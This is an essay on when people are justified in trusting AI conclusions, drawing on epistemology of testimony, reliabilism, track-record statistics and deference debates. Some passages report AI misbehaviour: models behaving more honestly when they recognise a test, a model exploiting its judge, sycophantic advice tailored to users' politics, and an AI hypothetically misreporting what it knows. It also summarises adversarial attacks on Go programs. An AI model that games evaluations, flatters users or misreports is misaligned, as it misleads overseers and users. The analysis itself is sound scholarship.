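One such question is what justifies trusting an expert's word. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) described a physics paper with 99 authors reporting how often a beam of light produced "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 relevant events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper, and none could have done the experiment alone.

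Hardwig argued that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim by having good reasons to think that someone else does. Such reasons are odd because learning that a physicist has evidence for a claim doesn't add to that evidence. A chain of people relying on one another must therefore end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig thought that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, and perhaps without fully understanding them, or only the community knows those things.

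With an AI's conclusion, this chain may not end with people who have the evidence. The 99 physicists had all the evidence as a group, though no single physicist did. In the Riemann hypothesis case, mathematicians can examine the checkers and their results, but even as a group they did not know the argument when they accepted the theorem.

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that opaque AI creates a further problem because science depends on trust as well as reliability. We can trust, in this sense, only someone who can take responsibility, because trust can be betrayed and a broken instrument can only disappoint us. Scientists trust their colleagues to be honest and to follow accepted procedures, and, Torsten Wilholt adds, to make acceptable choices about which errors to risk.

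According to Koskinen, philosophers who hold this view can accept a complicated instrument as long as some trustworthy person understands it and takes responsibility for it. Nobody has that kind of understanding of how an opaque AI application reaches its results. One response is to settle for reliability, or for a weaker notion of trust that machines can satisfy. Another is to treat the AI as a partial agent, although nobody can hold it responsible. A third is to treat the scientist and the AI as one agent, with the scientist answering for the whole. Koskinen thinks all three conflict with the usual account of trust in science, because the scientist would be answering for something they cannot understand.

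How serious this is depends on what the responsible person must understand. REDMOD's developers may be unable to explain a particular score in medical terms, but they can answer for how they chose the test's patients, counted errors and weighed missed cancers against false alarms. A doctor can trust them about those things and rely on the software. Still, someone who understood the mechanism might foresee a failure that the test did not cover. No comparable test exists for the ceasefire advice, so no one can answer for it in this way.

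### Choosing between experts

Trusting AIs by default doesn't help an evaluator when two of them give conflicting answers. Goldman studied the human version of this problem, in which a novice must choose between two experts and cannot become an expert in time. He considered five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, interests and biases, and past records. Some of these work better than others for AI.

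A novice may be able to judge an expert's argument directly, or may infer expertise from the way the expert argues. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned that quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. Smooth replies from an AI are even weaker evidence, for the same reason that good writing is no longer a sign that a proof is correct.

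Credentials are also weaker evidence of competence in an AI than in a person. Medical examinations test only part of what a doctor needs to know, but long experience with human students suggests that those who pass usually have many related abilities. An AI may pass the same examination without having them. Specialists can test an AI for those abilities separately, but only while they can judge its answers.

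Goldman illustrates how interests can bias experts with a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI earns no salary, but its developer has commercial interests, and training can teach the AI to please the user. Gema and colleagues' models, for instance, sometimes tailored advice to the user's politics. An evaluator can test for this more easily in an AI than in a human expert, by asking the same question in new conversations while appearing to want a different answer in each. A bias that all the available models share is harder to detect, just as Goldman thought novices would struggle to detect one that ran through an entire discipline.

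Goldman thought experts' past records might be a novice's best evidence. Whether or not the expert is human, a novice can use these records when the answers eventually become plain to everyone, as when people in Santa Fe look up to see whether a predicted eclipse has happened.

### When several models agree

Agreement from other experts seems to be the easiest evidence to collect, because anyone can ask five chatbots the same question. As with proof checkers, the value of agreement depends on whether the experts' errors are independent. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If the guru is right 80% of the time, so are the followers, but hearing from a thousand of them adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

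Bayes' theorem shows why. Suppose X and Y both endorse a claim. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is X's own ratio multiplied by

**P(Y endorses it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y endorses it, given that X does and it is false)**

If a second expert, Y, blindly follows the first, X, then Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that X is right by 1, which leaves them unchanged. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. Y's agreement is further evidence that X is right only if Y might have noticed a mistake by X.

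The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume experts are independent unless there is evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third person. Goldman's objection applies even more strongly to language models, whose developers often train them on overlapping text with similar methods.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far ten language models acting as judges shared their errors. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the judges always err together. The ten therefore gave only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for *n* judges with correlation *r*, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), gives the same figure. By this formula, five judges give about as much information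 as 2.7 independent ones, and no number of judges would give as much as five independent ones.

The loss can be even greater when an evaluator relies on unanimous agreement. Suppose five models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. With probability *r*, they all repeat an answer from a shared source that is also right 80% of the time, and otherwise they answer independently. The correlation between any two models' errors is then *r*. The results below assume that all five agree on a claim that initially had a 50% chance of being true.

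| Correlation between errors | Likelihood ratio when all five agree | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 0.21 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 85% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% |

A single model has a likelihood ratio of 4, and five independent models that agree have a combined ratio of 1,024. A correlation of 0.21 between the models reduces that to about 10, and at a correlation of 0.5, five models add little to one. When all five agree on a wrong answer, they have almost always shared a source. The exact loss depends on how the errors are distributed. Hossain and colleagues found that errors most judges share affect a consensus differently from errors concentrated in a smaller group.

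Choosing better models may not solve the problem of correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges they tested, even when the judges came from different companies.

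*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models may also have pulled the vote down. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but an evaluator who did not already know the law could not have told which model that was.

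A different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which grade work faster and more cheaply. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more effort on the task. Some of these may not have been errors, because the human graders whose marks were treated as correct sometimes disagreed.

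Goldman's analysis suggests looking for a second source that reaches its answer in a different way, or that examines the first source's reasons closely enough to catch a mistake. A doctor with a suspicious scan will usually learn more from a tissue sample than from consulting four more models, because what a pathologist sees under the microscope does not depend on the models' training.

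## What does a record of correct answers license?

A doctor can count how often an AI has been right without deciding whether it is a witness or an instrument. Under process reliabilism, this kind of success justifies accepting the AI's conclusions, although some defenders of the theory require more than a count of correct answers.

### Reliabilism about computers

Alvin Goldman, who proposed process reliabilism in 1979, later used the example of an espresso machine to explain why reliability is valuable. One good cup might be luck, but if a reliable machine made it and you still have the machine, the next cup will probably be good too.

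In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted reliabilism to computer simulations. Under their computational reliabilism, if a person believes a claim at a given time as a result of a reliable computer simulation, the belief is justified at that time, even if the person doesn't follow the computation.

Goldman's theory does not require S to know why the process is reliable either. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and hold that anyone who relies on a way of establishing reliability, such as a test procedure, must have reasons to think it works. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated might start from a random arrangement of households. If its random number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, so someone has to check the generator too. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

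They name four sources of reliability. The strongest is verification and validation. Engineers verify that a program solves its equations correctly, then validate it by comparing its results with measurements. Another is robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share. Two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy put the peak at almost the same time, although one predicted an epidemic 5% to 10% larger. Agreement between models, like agreement between chatbots, is good evidence only if they do not share a mistake.

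The remaining sources are expert knowledge and a history of successful and failed implementations, from which programmers learn which techniques to reuse. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak by itself, but give it more weight in fields such as climate science, where validation data are scarce. Trust in a neural network that reads scans has to rest mainly on validation, because engineers have no equation for the right answer to check the program against.

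### Accuracy is not enough

*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that even very accurate software may give no justification for accepting its conclusions. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who were wanted or convicted. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found a real difference between the two original sets of photographs. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

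Durán replies that nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal because of their face, however accurate the network is. What counts as a crime depends on law and society, and the network used no theory connecting either to the shape of a mouth. He therefore asks for three types of reliability indicator: technical performance, a connection to established science, and scrutiny by the wider community. He gives BenevolentAI as a good example, a system that used known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other scientists then warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and the researchers accepted that limit.

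Requiring a theory would be too strict if it ruled out REDMOD, whose texture features were not predicted by any theory of cancer. Durán allows for such cases, because he thinks later testing by the relevant community can justify the output of pure data analysis. The face network has a more basic problem. Its record covers two collections of photographs, neither of which includes a new suspect, and a difference in how people took or chose the photographs could have produced the same score.

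### Users, stakes and certifiers

Schmidt and Blatt raise three objections to computational reliabilism. The first is that reliability belongs to the person and the system together, as with the users who read "door, 100%" differently. The rescue robot also draws a radiation map, which is designed to detect radiation from solid objects and may miss other sources in a contaminated laboratory. An officer who knows this will read a clear area as "no solid source found", while one who doesn't may walk in.

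Schmidt and Blatt also object that Durán and Formanek never say how often a process has to be right to count as reliable. It must be right more than half the time, but that standard would be absurdly low for a radiation map. They use a well-known example to show that the required reliability depends on the stakes. Someone sees a long queue at the bank on Friday and decides to come back on Saturday, because they remember it being open on a Saturday. If a late deposit would mean a small fine, we would probably say they know the bank will be open, but if it would be disastrous, we would tell them to check.

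Pragmatic encroachment is the view that the stakes affect whether a person knows something, and many philosophers reject it. An opponent can say that the stakes change only how much evidence a person needs to accept a claim, not whether they know it. The practical advice is the same either way. The officer also needs separate error rates for false alarms, which waste time, and missed sources, which can kill people.

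The third objection is that most users cannot assess any of the four sources of reliability. They have to rely on certifiers, independent institutions that test systems against public standards. Certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, in which the developers list the main components, their design choices, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. Certifiers should also examine how well users are trained. Computational reliabilism therefore still requires some transparency, and for most users the justification depends on testimony, though from people who can be held accountable for it.

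Durán's partial reply is that the process includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain the algorithm, as well as the algorithm itself. An untrained officer would then make the process less reliable. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) develops a similar idea. It treats complementarity, in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, as one indicator of reliability. Durán also accepts that how much each indicator matters depends on the values at stake, and he could count certification as a form of community scrutiny.

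This reply makes the theory more plausible but less definite. Durán does not say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, so two careful evaluators could examine the same AI and disagree about whether it is reliable. Someone still has to measure how well actual users do with the system.

### What 300 correct answers show

A count of past answers is easier to interpret. Suppose an AI has answered 300 questions without an error. If its true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the probability of such a run is

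**(1 − p)³⁰⁰**

An AI with a 1% error rate would answer 300 questions without a mistake about 4.9% of the time, and a worse AI would do so less often. After 300 correct answers in a row, statisticians therefore put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 1%. For any record with no errors, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
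|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

A single error in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The chance that the AI's error rate is below 1% also depends on the prior odds, so the bound does not mean that this chance is 95%. Suppose 99 in 100 AIs of this kind have an error rate of 2%, and the other has a rate of 0.5%. The better AI is far more likely to answer all 300 questions correctly, but it is so much rarer that an AI with a perfect record still has about a 51% chance of having the 2% error rate.

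The calculation also assumes the cases are independent. If the 300 cases are scans from only 30 patients, mistakes on the same patient's scans tend to occur together, and the bound could be closer to 9.5%. If the developer has since updated the AI, the record covers only the old version.

Most importantly, the next case has to come from the same population as the earlier ones. Suppose the error rate is at most 1% for the kinds of cases in the record, but one in ten future cases is of a kind that never appeared there. The record sets no limit on the error rate for those new cases, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%.

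Durán gives two examples of unfamiliar cases. Face-recognition software that worked well before 2020 had trouble when people began wearing surgical masks. Until the old conditions return or someone adapts the software, he recommends suspending the judgement that it is reliable. His other example is NarxCare, which rates patients' risk of misusing drugs. It wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Evaluators could see that people had started wearing masks, but to recognise the woman's case as unfamiliar, someone had to think of her pets' prescriptions.

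### A record scored by outcomes

The best records use outcomes that become known regardless of the AI's answer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomized about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

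The cancers found at screening in the table come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
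| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but the 12% fall in interval cancers is not, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial's main purpose was to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by 20% or more, and it narrowly ruled out an increase that large.

Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the additional cancers found would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. So roughly two thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from fewer appearing afterwards. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and finding those would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. The expert panel doubts that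 this explains the result, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

### What the trial says about one woman's scan

The trial does not show how accurate the AI would be alone, because radiologists still read the mammograms. The trial's record is of the AI and the radiologists working together, as Schmidt and Blatt would expect.

About 8 in every 1,000 women in the AI group had a cancer that was found at screening or appeared afterwards. A positive result from the combined procedure has a likelihood ratio of 0.805 ÷ 0.015, or about 54, so it raises a typical woman's probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 30%. Interim results in *Augmentation or erosion?* are similar: radiologists recalled 2.2% of women for further tests and found cancer in 0.61% of all women screened, or about 28% of those recalled. A negative result lowers the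 probability to about 0.16%, or one in 630. A positive result is therefore a strong reason for more tests, even though the woman probably doesn't have cancer.

Applying these figures to her assumes that she is a typical participant. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in women with extremely dense breasts, screening with AI found 71.1% of cancers, compared with 60% without it. For such a woman, the procedure misses 28.9% of cancers, compared with 19.5% for a typical participant, so a negative result is less reassuring. Her age, her family history and her hospital's scanner each put her in a different group, and the procedure may have a different error rate in each.

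Philosophers call the choice between these groups the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But narrowing the class soon leaves too few cases for a precise estimate. If a group contains only 20 cancers and screening found 16, the best estimate of sensitivity is still 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%.

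Reliabilists face the same problem. Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, argues that we cannot say how reliable a process is until we can determine which range of cases to measure it over. This requires judging which differences between cases matter. Radiologists know that dense tissue can hide a tumour on an X-ray and that the day of the week does not affect the image, but they may not know what makes a case difficult for an opaque AI. Before the studies of race in chest X-rays, for example, few radiologists would have thought to sort patients by how staff had taken the image.

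A record may also fail to carry over from one country to another. Durán describes Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, as successful in the United States. But in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but hospitals there could not rely on the American record alone.

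### Records cover questions someone could score

Every question in an AI's track record has an answer that someone could find without relying on the AI. But evaluators often want the AI's help with questions nobody else can answer, and these may differ from the scored questions in ways that affect the AI's accuracy.

Durán discusses a neural network that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for each patient, and it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate, but patients with asthma in the data had done well because their asthma led doctors to treat them differently. If a hospital sent these patients home because the network had a good record, it would take away the care that had made the predictions true. The hospital would need to know how they would do without the usual treatment, but the record only covered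 patients who received it, and nobody could check predictions about going without it while doctors kept treating them.

An evaluator can look for warning signs by sorting the scored questions by difficulty. If accuracy falls steadily as the questions get harder, it will probably be lower still on questions nobody can score. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, for example, Haiku's approval was no longer evidence of a right answer on the harder questions. Accuracy that stays level would be more encouraging, though it could still drop on the next kind of question, just as the green emeralds observed so far do not rule out that all emeralds are grue.

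The government with the ceasefire offer has a similar problem. Its AI might have forecast 300 enemy troop movements correctly, but the 1% bound would apply only to forecasts of that kind, not to advice about whether to accept a ceasefire.

### Weak spots behind a high average

A model that scores high on easy questions may still answer them inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

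Some of this drop follows from arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes independent errors will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. This matters when an AI is used for a task with many steps, because one wrong step can spoil the result.

Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a single average would be too pessimistic about text questions and too optimistic about picture questions. Durán suggests rerunning an algorithm after a serious error, because an error that recurs is probably systematic. Asking a close variant of the question is also a useful test, since a model may reliably answer one version and fail another.

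Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Their questions are therefore good for finding weaknesses but overrepresent them, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, shows that a higher average score may not mean progress on a particular skill. Models' accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as their overall accuracy rose. GPT-6 Astra was worse than Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. A hospital that upgrades to an AI version with a higher overall score could therefore get worse results on the one task it cares about.

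### When an opponent chooses the cases

The history of computer Go shows what can happen when someone searches for a system's weaknesses. By 2022, Go programs had an excellent record. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, was even better.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. Amateurs could beat the new program, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it may have had little practice against such an odd strategy.

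Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

| Defence | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that people had built from the attack | The program never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won up to 92% of games |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | A new attacker won 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computing as the defence |
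| A different kind of neural network | Ring attacks still worked |

The defences made some attacks harder, especially when the program had more time to search for a move. But they gave little protection against variations that people handle easily.

Even if KataGo had won 300 games in a row, the 1% bound on its loss rate would have applied only to opponents like those it had already faced. Wang and colleagues deliberately trained an opponent that was different. The error bound for Freivalds's test does not require future cases to resemble past ones.

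An evaluator should therefore ask who or what will produce the next case. Unlike the tumours in a mammogram, fraudsters look for ways to fool the software that checks payments. AI training can produce the same effect without a human opponent, as when Kenton and colleagues' model learned to exploit its judge.

### When a system can recognise a test

A test record is also weaker evidence if the system can detect when it is being tested. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. The good test results were real but did not show how much the cars polluted on the road.

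Language models can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported evidence that some models were less likely to withhold or distort information when their reasoning showed awareness of a test. These models may therefore have behaved better in tests than they would in ordinary use.

Suppose one AI is always honest and another is honest only when it recognises a test. If the second AI recognises every test, both are equally likely to pass 300 of them. A perfect record then has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two, and another 3,000 tests of the same kind would not help an evaluator tell them apart.

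A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so recognition alone does not prove that its record is misleading. Researchers can check whether its behaviour changes by disguising some tests and comparing the results. They can also score an AI's work in ordinary use. The Swedish trial did this during women's real screening, so there was no separate test for the AI to recognise.

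## Should a more reliable AI's answer replace the evaluator's own reasons?

Suppose an AI has a good record that does carry over to the next patient. It has correctly diagnosed 95% of rashes like this one, and the doctor using it has correctly diagnosed 70% without it. The AI's answer is that an antibiotic caused the rash, but the doctor suspects a virus. Some philosophers think the AI's answer should replace the doctor's reasons for suspecting a virus, and others think the doctor should weigh those reasons together with the AI's answer.

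### The case for replacement

Replacing one's own reasons with an authority's answer is called *pre-emption*. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in 2012. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) sets out their main argument, which is about track records. If you always adopt the answers of a source that is right more often than you, your rate of mistakes falls to the source's rate. If you sometimes go back to your own judgement, you will probably make more mistakes than the source does. Under pre-emption, a doctor can still remember her reasons for suspecting a virus, but she stops using them to decide what caused a rash.

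The source does not have to be a person. Baril's review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* notes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that an AI can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions are. But the track-record argument depends only on how often a source is right, so it could apply to an AI without such expertise.

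Grundmann argues differently in *Preemptive Authority*, using the example of Sara, a pupil who learns that Einstein rejected the everyday idea that two events either happen at the same time or don't. Her own experience supports the everyday idea, but Einstein had the same kind of experience and took it into account. If Sara adds hers to his verdict, she counts that experience twice and moves away from a judgement she knows is better than her own. Grundmann compares her experience to seeing an object that looks red under a red lamp. Once you know about the lamp, the object's looking red is no evidence that it is red, however vivid the colour.

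This argument requires that Sara have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence Einstein lacks, that his judgement rests on something outside physics, or that the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer. Grundmann thinks that laypeople who consult experts usually meet all three conditions.

### The case for keeping one's own reasons

On the *total-evidence view*, people should treat an authority's answer as a strong reason and add it to their own reasons. Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy defend different versions of this view. Lackey thinks that pre-emption, where the authority's answer replaces a person's own reasons, is never appropriate. Jäger allows it in some cases, such as when the person knows nothing about the subject and the authority is very reliable.

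One objection to pre-emption is that authorities don't know everything. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, but the sky is clear and you cannot see it. Jan Constantin and Grundmann agree with Jäger that you should believe your eyes. They defend pre-emption by arguing that it does not apply here, because your eyes are as good as the astronomer's and the question is therefore outside the astronomer's special competence. Jäger objects that, on this view, the astronomer would lose authority over the question even if you looked up and saw the comet.

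Another objection is that pre-emption gives no weight to agreement with the authority. *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices* (Leonard, 2025) gives an example in which an expert physician tells Fiona, who has a sore foot, that she has condition A. In a second version, a medical intern has also examined the evidence independently and reached the same diagnosis. Leonard thinks Fiona should be at least slightly more confident in the second version, but pre-emption implies that she should be equally confident in both, because the physician's word replaces the intern's. Dormandy makes a similar argument about a person's own reasons when they support the authority's answer.

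Lackey also objects that pre-emption leaves people unable to reject absurd advice, such as a doctor's instruction to take 4,000 pills an hour. Grundmann replies that pre-emption replaces only reasons from the expert's own field, so a patient can still notice that other doctors disagree or that nobody could swallow so many pills. He adds that a true answer can seem absurd. A rope tied tightly around the equator and then lengthened by 12 metres can stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people guess that the gap would be near zero. An evaluator who receives an absurd-sounding answer from an AI would therefore want to know how often its absurd-sounding answers have been right, which may differ greatly from its overall accuracy.

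One can accept that AIs can be authorities and still reject pre-emption. Rico Hauswald, for example, has argued that some AI systems qualify as authorities, but Jäger lists him with Lackey among the philosophers who reject pre-emption entirely. In *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism*, Hauswald also criticises weaker versions of pre-emption, some of which cannot explain how a layperson could rationally continue to disagree with an authority.

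### Lange's conditions for deferring to an AI

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the total-evidence view to AI and argues that pre-emption is riskier with an AI than with a human expert. Because the system is so accurate, people may assume that its answer already reflects whatever they know. The AI may also give no sign of uncertainty on questions it can't answer reliably. A doctor who replaces medical reasons with its unexplained answer no longer has any medical reasons.

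Lange's user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations.

| Condition | How it might arise with the rash |
|---|---|
| The question is outside the area in which people have validated the AI | The developers tested the AI only on adults, and the patient is a baby |
| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | An audit finds that the AI often misses infections on dark skin |
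| A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees | An experienced dermatologist diagnoses a virus |
| The user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider | The patient never opened the box of antibiotics |

These conditions are sensible, but they bring Lange's view closer to Grundmann's than the names of the views suggest. Grundmann also makes exceptions for evidence the expert lacks and for questions outside the expert's field. If none of Lange's conditions holds, the doctor defers and their own opinion plays no part, even though Lange defines the AI's answer as a reason to combine with the user's own reasons.

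Lange thinks few current systems deserve this default. The closest are narrow tools, such as medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical tests and let clinicians question odd results.

### A calculation

To compare the two views with numbers, suppose the AI and the doctor answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, and the AI's mistakes are independent of the doctor's.

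| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 665 | 35 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 285 | 15 |

They disagree on 320 questions, and the AI is right on 285 of these, or 89%. The odds formula gives the same result. The AI's answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, and the doctor's contrary opinion multiplies the odds by 0.30 ÷ 0.70:

**19 × 3/7 ≈ 8.1, a probability of about 89%**

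When the doctor and the AI agree, the AI is right on 665 of 680 questions, or 98%. The doctor's opinion therefore changes how confident anyone should be in the AI's answer, but that answer is always the more likely one. A doctor who always adopts it will be right 95% of the time. One who overrides it whenever they disagree will be right 70% of the time, the same as without the AI, and one who overrides it in a random half of disagreements will be right 82.5% of the time.

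The track-record argument is therefore correct about which answer to choose. A doctor who weighs the total evidence properly will choose the same answer as one who pre-empts, but they will not be equally confident in it, which matters when they can investigate further. Suppose a laboratory test settles any question for certain, but the hospital can afford only 320 tests. A doctor who pre-empts is 95% sure of every answer and has no reason to test one rather than another. Testing 320 answers at random would find about 16 of the AI's 50 mistakes, while testing the 320 disagreements would find 35 and raise accuracy from 95% to 98.5%.

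All of this depends on the doctor's mistakes being independent of the AI's. Suppose the same symptoms mislead both, so that the doctor is also wrong on 40 of the AI's 50 mistakes. They would disagree on 270 questions, and the AI would be right on 260 of them, or 96%, so a disagreement would be slight evidence that the AI was *right*.

Grundmann could also question the assumption of independence. If the AI had already weighed everything the doctor knows as well as possible, the doctor's opinion would add nothing, and the AI would be just as likely to be right whether or not the doctor agreed. The dispute is therefore partly empirical. A hospital can sort past cases by whether the doctor agreed with the AI and compare the AI's accuracy in the two groups. The doctors would need to have recorded their opinions before seeing the AI's answer, because otherwise some of the agreement would be deference.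 If the AI's accuracy is 95% in both groups, the doctor's opinion can be set aside. If it is 98% in one and 89% in the other, the opinion is worth keeping. The result may well differ between a specialist and a patient.

### Bostrom's principle of deference

The case for pre-emption becomes stronger as the AI becomes more reliable. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom proposed a principle of epistemic deference, under which we should defer whenever feasible to an AI far more capable than any human, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. The table shows how little the opinion of someone who is right 70% of the time would then matter.

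| AI's accuracy | Chance it is right if the person agrees | Chance it is right if the person disagrees | Likelihood ratio needed to cancel its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 63% | 4 |
| 95% | 98% | 89% | 19 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 99.96% | 99.8% | 999 |

At 99.9% accuracy, the total-evidence view and pre-emption are almost impossible to tell apart. But Bostrom's principle is about what a superintelligence believes, and people would have only what it told them. An AI could know that the diamond had left the vault and still report that it was there. The table's figures are for the accuracy of the answers people receive, so an evaluator cannot infer them from how much the AI knows.

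*Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it* (Tsai and Ku, 2024) responds to the worry that people who leave their decisions to machines will lose practical wisdom, which Aristotle called phronesis. As an alternative, it proposes a "principle of epistemic heed", under which people would heed a superintelligence's output whenever possible while exercising their own reason as much as possible.

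### When private evidence should reverse the AI's answer

A general opinion that is right 70% of the time cannot outweigh an AI that is right 95% of the time, but a single important fact that the AI doesn't know can. In another of Leonard's examples, a botanist identifies a plant as poison ivy, but you know that it is poison oak painted to look like poison ivy. Leonard points out that even defenders of pre-emption would not tell you to defer, because you know something important that the botanist does not.

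The last column of the table shows how strong such evidence has to be. Suppose the doctor learns that the patient never opened the box of antibiotics. The patient might have taken tablets from another box, but suppose an unopened box is 100 times as likely if the antibiotic did not cause the rash as if it did. The odds in favour of the AI's answer then fall from 19:1 to 19:100. This lowers the probability that the antibiotic was to blame from 95% to 16%, so the doctor should reject the AI's answer.

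A weaker clue would not be enough. If the patient's brother has a similar rash, and that is five times as likely when the antibiotic is not to blame, the odds that the AI is right fall to 19 to 5, or about 79%. Two independent clues of this strength would lower the odds to 19 to 25, making the AI's answer more likely wrong than right.

Both calculations assume that the AI did not have these facts. If its input had already included the brother's rash, its answer would reflect the rash, and the doctor would count it twice. The doctor can often avoid this problem by giving the AI the new fact and asking again, as Lange suggests. It would be best to ask in a new conversation and without mentioning a virus, because an AI may change its answer to agree with the user.

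When two AIs that are each right 95% of the time disagree, and their mistakes are independent, their answers cancel out. The doctor can then only choose between them using their own opinion, which is still just 70% likely to be right, so the doctor has a good reason to order a test.

### How people and AIs do together

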